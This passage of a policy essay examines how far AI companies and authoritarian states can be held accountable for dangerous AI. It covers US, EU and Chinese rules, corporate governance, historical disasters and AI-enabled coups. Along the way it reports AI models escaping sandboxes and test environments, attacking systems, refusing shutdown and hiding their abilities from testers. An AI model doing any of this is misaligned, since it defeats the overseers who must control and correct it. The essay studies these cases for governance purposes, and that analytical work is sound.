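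Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that outside questioning had some effect, though Anthropic may have been heading for the same conclusion anyway. The announcement came in an amended filing to the American securities regulator, and a company that misleads investors in such a filing can get into serious legal trouble. Investors therefore have legal protection against being misled about AI risk that the rest of the public mostly lacks.

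The attorneys general are in a stronger position than METR or Redwood. A company can contest a subpoena in court but can't lawfully ignore it, and it doesn't get to choose the investigator. But attorneys general usually act only after the harm is done, and a state attorney general's office has few people who could interpret a million messages between AI agents.

### Who can overrule the founders

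A critical report matters more if someone with power over the company's leaders reads it. In an ordinary public company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic's arrangement is different, according to Fortune's report on the company's October 2026 filing to go public. A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. A single special share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. It belongs to a holding company of the seven co-founders, so the founders can outvote all other shareholders combined.

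The founders would also keep that vote after donating 80% of their equity, as each has pledged to do, because the donations would not weaken the special share. Their control ends only when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

This arrangement helps protect safety because shareholders who wanted Anthropic to drop an expensive safeguard, such as its filters against biological weapons, couldn't outvote the founders. But shareholders who thought Anthropic was being reckless couldn't outvote them either. A good part of the pressure on a large corporation normally comes from the market and its investors, and Anthropic has given up much of the pressure from investors.

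The trust is meant to fill the gap. The directors it appoints can question and replace the chief executive, and the trustees don't profit if a risky model sells well. By Bovens's test, that makes the board a real forum. But the public doesn't choose the trustees, and the trust's power can be amended, although it has no end date. A lot depends on whether the trustees would use that power in a crisis.

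OpenAI's experience shows how hard it can be to hold an AI company to account, even for a board with full legal authority over it. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being candid with it. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, many of them with valuable shares at stake, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone.

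### The White House accord

The American government's main response to the summer's incidents was another set of promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Mascellino sets out its four steps:

1. Each company monitors and controls what its models can do during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
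2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the problems get fixed.

The accord's system is much like the one large companies use to check their financial accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee, but it lacks the legal backing. American law requires listed companies to have these financial checks. A public board inspects the auditors, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison.

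Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement states no consequences for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), which adds that the companies were already doing some of what it asks or had promised to. The outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead, a small change on paper that would make companies answer to a body outside the company.

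Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It adopted its charter on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Its leaders warned companies that they wouldn't tolerate late notification of incidents, and one of the leaders is building a system for developers to report them. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first official meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules, so it isn't clear what the task force would do about late notification.

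On December 3 the six companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December requirement on auditing by signing a contract, before any audit is done.

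However, a voluntary promise can gain legal force later. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can treat a broken public promise as deception. After Facebook misled users about privacy, the commission put it under a binding order in 2012. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for violating that order. The commission needed most of a decade, and Facebook carried on with much the same business, but the case is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can compel a global corporation.

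### Who inspects, and who can stop a release

Binding rules for frontier developers already exist, and more are coming. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules in August 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the three US federal bills, FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE.

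| Law or bill | Who inspects the developer | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Nobody routinely; developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents | No state official |
| RAISE Act (New York) | A state office reviews what developers report | No state official |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 | No state official |
| AI Act (European Union) | The European Commission or experts it appoints | The Commission, which can restrict or withdraw a model |
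| FRONTIER (bill) | Independent verification organisations | The federal government |
| MONITOR (bill) | Independent verification organisations | The federal government, whose approval every advanced model would need |
| SAFE (bill) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The commerce secretary |

The state laws mostly require disclosure. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and they must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Illinois goes further by requiring audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first that any state has required of frontier developers.

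The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first offence in New York. If a company expects a new model to earn $10 million a day, delaying its release by two and a half hours would lose the company more than that fine. Shavell's model of companies that can't pay for all the harm they cause hardly applies here, because a frontier developer could easily pay these fines. The European maximum is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, as much as it would lose by delaying the same model for 150 days.

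The 2026 incidents also show how much these laws can miss. A 15-day reporting deadline counted from August 12, when OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach, would have fallen on August 27, two weeks before the company wrote to Services Australia. But SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, so it probably didn't qualify, and the report would have gone to a Californian office rather than the Australian government. The European rules apply to models that a company has put on the market. They may not cover the unreleased research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Legislators wrote these laws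 largely for released products, but the 2026 incidents came from models that companies were still testing.

SAFE, the bill from Beyer and Jacobs, comes closest to covering such models, because its testing would start before broad internal use. The government would set the safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. Officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre could also cap how fast a developer's models gained capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. In effect, they could forbid a company from handing all of its AI research over to AI.

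MONITOR would work like a licence, but private organisations rather than the government would do the testing. FRONTIER also relies on private testers and contains no binding federal safety standards, so the government could block a dangerous model without a fixed rule about what counts as dangerous. That gives officials flexibility under uncertainty, but also gives companies more room to argue that a decision was arbitrary.

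The US government may already be able to stop an American developer from releasing a model, even without a new law. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current practice of approving advanced models before release. If they are right, this is control in Bovens's sense, because officials can hold up a model in private without the company or the government having to explain anything to anyone else.

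Taken literally, then, premise 3 is false for these companies. Courts have jurisdiction over their offices and can summon their executives, and in Europe a regulator can already take a model off the market. The weaker premise that nobody compels them enough at present fits the evidence from 2026 much better. That summer, OpenAI could meet every requirement of American law and still decide for itself what to investigate, who could help and when to stop.

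### How companies shape the rules

The critics could reply that a power to compel companies means little if companies decide who uses it, and they have some good evidence. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and would have let the attorney general sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected, and the governor vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, doesn't require that shutdown ability. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. After months of industry lobbying, the state's governor negotiated that down to $1 million before the act became law.

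AI companies and their investors also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It first set out to defeat Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. In both cases a company or its leaders were paying to influence who would write its rules, though someone who favours regulation may prefer Anthropic's donation.

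Anthropic's lobbying is harder to defend. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Hashim is a critic, and the bill was a discussion draft. Still, Amodei had called in June for the government to be able to block releases, and the case for having a careful developer at the frontier rests largely on the company's reputation for wanting tough rules. The White House also accommodated the industry in September, when Trump said he would consult it before naming someone to oversee the accord.

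Yet companies have lost some important fights. Many of them wanted Congress to override state AI laws, which would have replaced a growing number of rules with one, or with none. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 a draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September also included an override. It would have required developers to guard against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By December, none of the three bills would override stronger state laws, and Trahan had dropped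 the idea from her own.

Voters probably had something to do with it. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey from September, three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent major damage. In November, the Democrats won control of Congress. Lobbyists do best when few people are paying attention, and many people were paying attention after a run of AI break-ins. That's an encouraging sign that democracies can correct themselves, though it took break-ins at a major technology platform and a national health system.

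None of this has become federal law. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican co-sponsor, and it is still a discussion draft. It would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as it became law, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later. If Congress had passed it the week it appeared, those measures would have taken effect in June 2028.

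## Whether authoritarian states manage dangerous technology worse

Premise 3 is nearly true by definition for a totalitarian state. Its citizens can't vote their rulers out, sue them or read an independent inquiry into what they did. Foreign governments can refuse to sell it chips, which gives them some control but doesn't make its rulers accountable. How much this lack of accountability matters is less clear. If unaccountable rulers handle dangerous technology about as well as elected ones, it is a good reason to oppose dictatorship but gives little support to the critics' argument about AI risk.

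No country has yet had an AI catastrophe, so most of the evidence comes from famines, earthquakes and industrial accidents. Evidence on AI itself comes mainly from China, the only authoritarian state whose developers are close to the frontier.

### Famines and earthquakes

The economist Amartya Sen made the critics' best-known claim in *Development as Freedom* (1999), where he wrote that no functioning democracy had ever had a famine. He argued that rulers don't go hungry themselves, but elected ones lose office if voters starve, and a free press warns them early. India has had several severe droughts since independence in 1947, but no famine on the scale of Bengal's in 1943, which killed two to three million people under British rule.

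China's famine of 1959–61 followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise the country rapidly. Local officials had competed to report record harvests, and the state based its share of the grain on those inflated reports. According to Sen, the authorities believed at the height of the famine that they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. In the summer of 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a letter to Mao, who dismissed him and purged officials suspected of agreeing with him.

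Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, put the death toll at 16.5 to 45 million. They found that the countryside kept enough food on average to avoid a severe famine, and that death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per person. The state had fixed its food quotas in advance and took larger shares from regions it expected to be productive, so those regions lost the most when harvests fell short. A democracy could also set bad quotas, but it's much harder to imagine one keeping to them through years of mass death.

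Sen's claim has exceptions or near-exceptions. The political scientist Olivier Rubin points to the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people died of hunger under elected governments. Each death toll was far lower than China's. Sen's defenders can say that Malawi and Niger were not really functioning democracies, but each exclusion of this kind makes the claim less informative.

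Sen himself supplied a more important qualification. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's higher death rate in ordinary years caused more excess deaths every eight years or so than China's entire famine. Indian voters and newspapers punished a government that let a famine happen, but not one that tolerated chronic undernourishment and poor clinics. If AI causes harm gradually, as people hand over one decision after another, pressure from voters and the press may not help much.

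The economist Matthew Kahn's *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005) compares deaths from earthquakes, floods, storms, landslides and extreme temperatures in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had about as many disasters as poor ones but fewer deaths. Kahn estimated that a country of 100 million people would have 764 fewer disaster deaths a year if its income per person rose from $2,000 to $14,000. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

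Democracies tend to be richer, and adjusting for income can only partly separate the effect of democracy from that of wealth. Earthquake deaths also depend on building codes and rescue services, and providing these is quite different from managing a technology that the state itself wants. But a government that hides deaths looks safer in Kahn's data than it is, so the gap between open and closed countries may be wider than he found.

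In *Earthquake Propensity and the Politics of Mortality Prevention* (2011), Philip Keefer, Eric Neumayer and Thomas Plümper studied only earthquakes, asking which governments prepare more when their country is more prone to them. Old democracies prepared more than young ones, and autocracies with well-established ruling parties prepared more than other autocracies. China's Communist Party is among the most established ruling parties, so evidence about autocracies in general may make China look worse than it should.

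### Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk

Soviet specialists knew years before the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 that the plant's type of reactor had a dangerous flaw. Inserting the control rods, which should shut the reactor down, could briefly raise its power. Physicists saw this happen in tests at a plant in Lithuania in 1983, but the designers hadn't fixed it and Chernobyl's operators didn't know how serious it was. In 1986 Soviet officials mostly blamed the operators, and an international group of nuclear safety advisers accepted much of their account. The group revised its view in 1992, when it had better information about the design.

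After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the Soviet authorities waited about 36 hours before evacuating the nearest town, where almost 50,000 people lived. They announced the accident nearly three days after it happened, once detectors at a Swedish power station had picked up the radiation. They let the May Day parade in Kyiv go ahead, and many children went on drinking milk contaminated with radioactive iodine. By 2005 doctors had recorded more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people exposed when young, and UN scientists attribute a large part of them to that milk.

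The authorities hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak for 13 years. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took the hospital records. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's party chief during the outbreak and was now Russia's president, admitted that the military was responsible. Two years later Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map in the journal *Science* showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

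In both cases senior officials knew a good deal, and the damage came from keeping that information from reactor operators, doctors and parents, which even a ruler with perfect information could have done.

Sverdlovsk also shows that a closed state can learn from an accident without making anyone else safer. According to Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the weapons programme who later emigrated to the United States, the Soviet Union expanded its anthrax production and moved it to a more remote site in Kazakhstan.

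### Bhopal, Fukushima and the 737 MAX

India had elections, courts and a free press in December 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed several thousand people within days. Union Carbide, an American company, owned most of the business that ran the plant. A leak had killed a worker there in 1981, and company engineers from the United States had listed hazards in 1982. That year a local journalist, Rajkumar Keswani, began publishing articles warning of a catastrophe. The state's labour minister told the legislature that the city was in no danger. In 1989 Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million, and no court ever tried its chief executive.

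Japan was much richer than India and had known since 2002 that TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant, had falsified safety records. The company's chairman and president resigned over the scandal. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima, where the reactors stood about 10 metres above the sea. Managers asked for more research instead of building defences, and three reactors melted down after the tsunami of March 2011. An inquiry by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between TEPCO, the government and regulators. The nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

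The Boeing 737 MAX is probably the worst case for critics of authoritarian states, because it involved a second accident. In October 2018, a flight-control program that relied on a single sensor pushed down the nose of a Lion Air plane, and 189 people died in the crash. American regulators had left much of the safety certification to Boeing employees. That December, the regulators estimated that without a fix the fault might cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but they let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed, killing 157 people. China's aviation regulator was the first regulator to ground the model, one day after the crash, and the American regulator followed two days later.

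Before each of these disasters, somebody knew about the danger and somebody outside had the legal power to act. OpenAI was in a very similar position in the summer of 2026, when its own staff had warned its executives. A free press didn't help much at Bhopal, where the local newspaper had published the warning.

The democracies did better in the days after an accident. Japan began evacuating people around Fukushima the same evening and soon restricted contaminated milk and vegetables, and UN scientists don't expect a detectable rise in cancer from the radiation. Japan wasn't fully open either, since TEPCO took two months to admit that the reactors had melted down. Wealth surely helped too, and so did the experience of Chernobyl, which had shown the danger of contaminated milk.

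### The first accident and the second

Accountability seems to prevent repeat disasters better than first ones. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors and set up a more independent regulator. After Bhopal, the US Congress made chemical plants tell their neighbours what they stored. Congress also tightened aircraft certification in 2020, but only after the second 737 MAX crash.

Closed states also learn from disasters, but less reliably. Soviet engineers modified the remaining Chernobyl-type reactors, and none has exploded since. China hid the SARS epidemic for months in 2002–03, then built an online system so that hospitals could report new diseases directly to Beijing. But local officials still had reason to hide bad news. When a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, officials there kept early cases out of the system, and police reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang,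 for warning his colleagues.

An open state's ability to learn from accidents doesn't help if the first one destroys the country. Suppose an open and a closed state each have a 20% chance per decade of a serious accident, but the open state fixes the problem permanently after its first accident and the closed state never does. Over five decades, the closed state can expect one accident on average, and the open state 0.67. But both have the same 67% chance of at least one accident.

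The open state does better if it can learn from near misses. If half of its accidents gave a warning first and somebody always acted on it, its chance of disaster would fall to 10% per decade and 41% over five decades. So accountability can reduce the risk of an irreversible AI disaster, but only if outsiders learn about the near misses and can force a response. American regulators still let the planes fly after the Lion Air crash, which was a much clearer warning than any near miss.

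### Cameras after a protest

An authoritarian state can also harm people by managing a technology competently, as with surveillance. The best evidence is *AI-tocracy* (2023), in which the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao and colleagues studied how Chinese local governments buy facial-recognition AI.

Beraja and colleagues combined almost three million Chinese government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with more than 9,000 episodes of unrest from a global database of news reports. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI, and more high-resolution cameras to go with it, in the quarter after unrest in their area. To check whether this was only because growing cities have more protests and buy more of everything, they also used differences in weather, which affect whether people protest but have no obvious effect on what police departments buy.

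"AI-tocracy", a study of China, uses weather to test whether facial-recognition AI reduces unrest. Certain weather normally makes unrest more likely, but it led to less unrest where local governments had already bought a lot of the technology than it did elsewhere. This evidence is indirect because places that buy many cameras may also have more police or stricter censors, though the study adjusts for differences such as wealth. The data also omit unrest that no journalist reported, and heavy surveillance might discourage reporting as well as protest.

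The government's spending also helped the industry. In the two years after winning a government contract, companies released about 49% more software products than they had before, for commercial customers as well as the state. They also became more likely to export. Spending on repression therefore funded innovation, which improved the tools of repression. The study covers facial recognition, so it doesn't show that authoritarian rule helps a country build frontier models.

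*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) counts 201 Chinese export deals for facial-recognition AI since 2008, against 128 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. American AI exports showed no such bias. The buyers' institutions tended to weaken around the time of the purchases, but the exports may not have caused the decline, because a government that is becoming more repressive would buy surveillance technology anyway.

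Beraja and colleagues give the critics a reason to fear authoritarian control of AI, but it has little to do with the uncorrected errors in premise 2.

### What a Chinese developer must do before release

China controls the release of AI products more tightly than the United States does. Since August 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before offering the service to the Chinese public. Under a 2024 standard, companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers have to be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything.

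These rules were written mainly to prevent forbidden speech. Services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. The rules also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, a weakness they share with the American and European laws.

Official Chinese documents now treat loss of control as a danger too. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this to a safety framework from September 2024, which said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". Guidelines from May 2026 tell developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and they reserve final decisions for users. China hasn't proposed putting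 independent monitors inside companies, though its standards let developers commission outside assessments.

The latest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), comes from TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee under the internet regulator. It describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that humans could lose control of the speed and direction of this improvement. The American accord of September 2026 contains nothing as strong. But the framework also makes innovation the "first priority" and lists foreign export controls among the safety risks.

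The framework isn't legally binding, but it gives regulators a standard to judge companies by, as the law professor Wen Yuheng explained on Chinese television, according to Huaqiao's *AI safety governance, upgraded again!* (2026). That may matter more in China than a voluntary commitment does in America, because Chinese regulators have many informal ways to punish a company that falls short.

China still has no national AI law. Its cabinet planned to submit one in 2023 and again in 2024, then dropped it from the following year's plan. Caixin's *China will speed up basic, comprehensive AI legislation* (2026) reports that on November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation and create safety standards for AI's whole life cycle, but gave no date. *How to respond to the risk of AI replacing jobs?* (Zhou, 2026) lists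 other parts of the plan, including lower compliance costs for companies and test zones where they can make mistakes under supervision. The agency also wants developers to disclose risks promptly and report incidents on their own initiative, much as California's SB 53 does.

### The warning in Qiushi

Two weeks later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance* (2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop unexpected goals and might even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the passage on November 27 in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026).

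Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports his view but adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. The essay asks governments to leave industry room to experiment and complains about export controls and exclusive clubs of countries, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down. Meanwhile, the Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

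The essay is modest evidence for the view that self-interest makes rulers careful, since the fear of losing control now evidently appears in the party's main journal. But the warnings haven't yet led to a law or a halt in development. Amodei and Altman also warned of catastrophe while their companies kept developing AI.

Chinese officials can also discuss this danger more easily when an American company has caused it. After the Hugging Face attack, Zhong (2026) wrote in *Who should take the blame for AI possibly losing control?*, published on *Qiushi*'s website, that the incident proved what was wrong with America's market-led approach. A month later Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. A Soviet-style system would acknowledge the American accident and hide the Chinese one. We don't know how China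 would handle a serious accident of its own, and an official who praised the party's foresight in July would be embarrassed to report one.

### Control for the party and safety for everyone

Chinese officials use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and their documents tend not to distinguish the two. Framework 3.0 lists producing "illegal information" as a safety problem in the same chapter as a model deceiving its testers. Under Chinese law, this includes fraud and instructions for terrorism, but also calls to end one-party rule. A chatbot would fail its assessment if it frankly discussed the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, but facial-recognition software that helped police find protesters would be working as intended.

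Much of this control protects ordinary people. Wang's plan covers deepfakes, algorithmic discrimination and the protection of children and the elderly, and a model that nobody can shut down threatens Chinese citizens as much as their rulers. But protecting the public and protecting the state become different goals when the state causes the harm. If the police bought a dangerous AI system, the officials who could stop a company from selling a chatbot might have no power over it, and a newspaper that investigated could get into trouble.

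Chinese companies themselves are held to account. In November 2020 regulators stopped the finance company Ant from selling shares to the public two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. The following year they fined Alibaba, the technology group he also founded, $2.8 billion for abusing its market power. A Chinese developer has to explain itself to officials who can ruin it, which meets Bovens's definition better than anything OpenAI faced in 2026. The critics are therefore wrong to put global corporations and authoritarian states in the same position, because Chinese corporations answer to the state, which itself answers to nobody.

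That arrangement might work well for a danger the party cares about, since one order from Xi could probably stop frontier training. But if the party has ordered companies to hurry, an engineer who thinks the order is dangerous has nobody independent to tell.

### What developers publish about safety

Chinese developers publish much less about safety than the leading American ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that 31 of these models had their own published safety results, only nine of them by the day of release. The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

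The companies may have tested those models in private, and the law required them to test public chatbots. But when only a regulator sees an assessment, outside researchers can't use it to find what the regulator missed. SemiAnalysis also counted every release, including minor versions that may not have needed separate tests. The reported figures don't include an American total for comparison.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares countries. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3, before the attack on Hugging Face. The table gives the companies' overall grades and their grades in three of the six areas.

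| Developer | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | C+ | B- | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | F | D | F |
| xAI | United States | F | D- | D | F |
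| DeepSeek | China | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F | D- | F |

On the index's scale, where an A is worth 4, the five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. Three of the American companies account for most of that gap. The other two, Meta and xAI, average 0.99. Mistral scored lowest, although it is based in the European Union and so is subject to some of the strictest AI rules in the world. Both xAI and Mistral scored below Alibaba, which they shouldn't have if democracy made developers careful.

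The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own actions. None of the three had published a safety framework, and the reviewers called a strategy of deferring entirely to the government on very advanced AI "complete passivity". They also criticized the American leaders. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

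Some of this is already out of date. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that around the beginning of December DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk, with stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models. Another Chinese company, MiniMax, withheld some abilities of its new M4 model from the public version. It said that the model had escaped from a sandbox during testing and attacked the company's own infrastructure. Ma writes for *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper with every reason to flatter Chinese companies, but MiniMax would be unlikely to have announced the attack if it wanted to hide its accidents.

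### Accidents that nobody counted

There are very few cases to compare. Two of the three famous nuclear power accidents, Three Mile Island and Fukushima, happened in democracies. The third, Chernobyl, was by far the worst, but its bad reactor design can explain a lot of that. Someone could make either system look careless by choosing examples selectively, such as Bhopal and the 737 MAX for democracies or Sverdlovsk and Wuhan for authoritarian states.

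Differences in wealth complicate these comparisons. The Soviet Union was poorer than Japan, and China in 1959 was poorer still. China now trains frontier models and is rich enough to pay for good engineers and careful tests. It has also had decades to learn from other countries' accidents.

The disasters missing from the record probably matter more. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a secret Soviet plant in the Urals and contaminated a large area. The Soviet government did not admit it until 1989. In 1975 the Banqiao dam in central China collapsed and tens of thousands of people died. The government kept the death toll secret for about 30 years. Historians know as much as they do about Soviet accidents because the Soviet Union fell and some of its officials started talking. The Chinese Communist Party is still in power and decides who can read its archives. Any count of known disasters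 therefore makes closed states look safer than they are, by an amount nobody can estimate.

Democracies also keep secrets, especially military ones. The CIA learned of the explosion in the Urals within a few years but did not tell the public, even though Americans living near nuclear waste in the United States might have wanted to know about it.

Foreigners learned about Chernobyl because the wind carried fallout to Sweden. They can also test Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, as the British institute did with Kimi K3. But if an unreleased model broke out of its developer's systems and attacked only Chinese servers, it would leave no trace that other countries could detect.

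## Whether AI frees its controllers from accountability, in democracies too

Elections and courts restrain a leader partly because no leader can govern alone. Police officers, tax officials and soldiers have to carry out a leader's orders, and some of them refuse when an order is plainly illegal. If AI systems could do their jobs, an elected president might be able to ignore a court ruling that no earlier president could have ignored. This danger would extend beyond the corporations and totalitarian states that critics worry about to the democratic governments that are supposed to keep both in check.

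### Orders that soldiers didn't carry out

On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the doors and drag the legislators out, but his troops didn't do it. Within three hours of the declaration, 190 legislators had got into the building and voted unanimously to end martial law. The constitution gave them that power, but they could use it only because the soldiers held back.

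One officer's refusal is rarely enough to stop a crackdown. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army court-martialled him, and other commanders sent their troops in.

Suppose a president needs 20 commanders to seize power illegally, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is only about 12%. But commanders watch one another, and one who expects the plot to succeed has a strong reason to join. Political scientists therefore often treat a coup as a coordination problem, in which the plotters have to convince each person that the others will go along.

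*Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong post, applies this to AI. Dictators often guard against coups by setting up rival armed forces. Democracies rely more on officers' professional norms, the legitimacy of elected government, and many officials who can each block a decision. All of these protections depend on a plotter needing many people's cooperation.

If 20 copies of one AI model replaced the 20 commanders, their decisions would not be independent. Training that made one copy obey an illegal order would probably make the others obey it too. But a model that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse them in all 20 posts, and the threat of a court martial would not deter it. AI soldiers could therefore be a stronger check on a president than human soldiers, or no check at all, depending on who trains them and whether anyone else can verify the result.

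### Loyal machines

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the Oxford research group Forethought describe three risk factors for this danger. None of them requires an AI system to escape human control.

AI loyal to an institution's leader could weaken that leader's accountability. A government that replaced soldiers and officials with systems built to follow the leader's orders would lose the people who might have refused them. This could happen openly and for respectable reasons, since generals want the drones they buy to follow orders.

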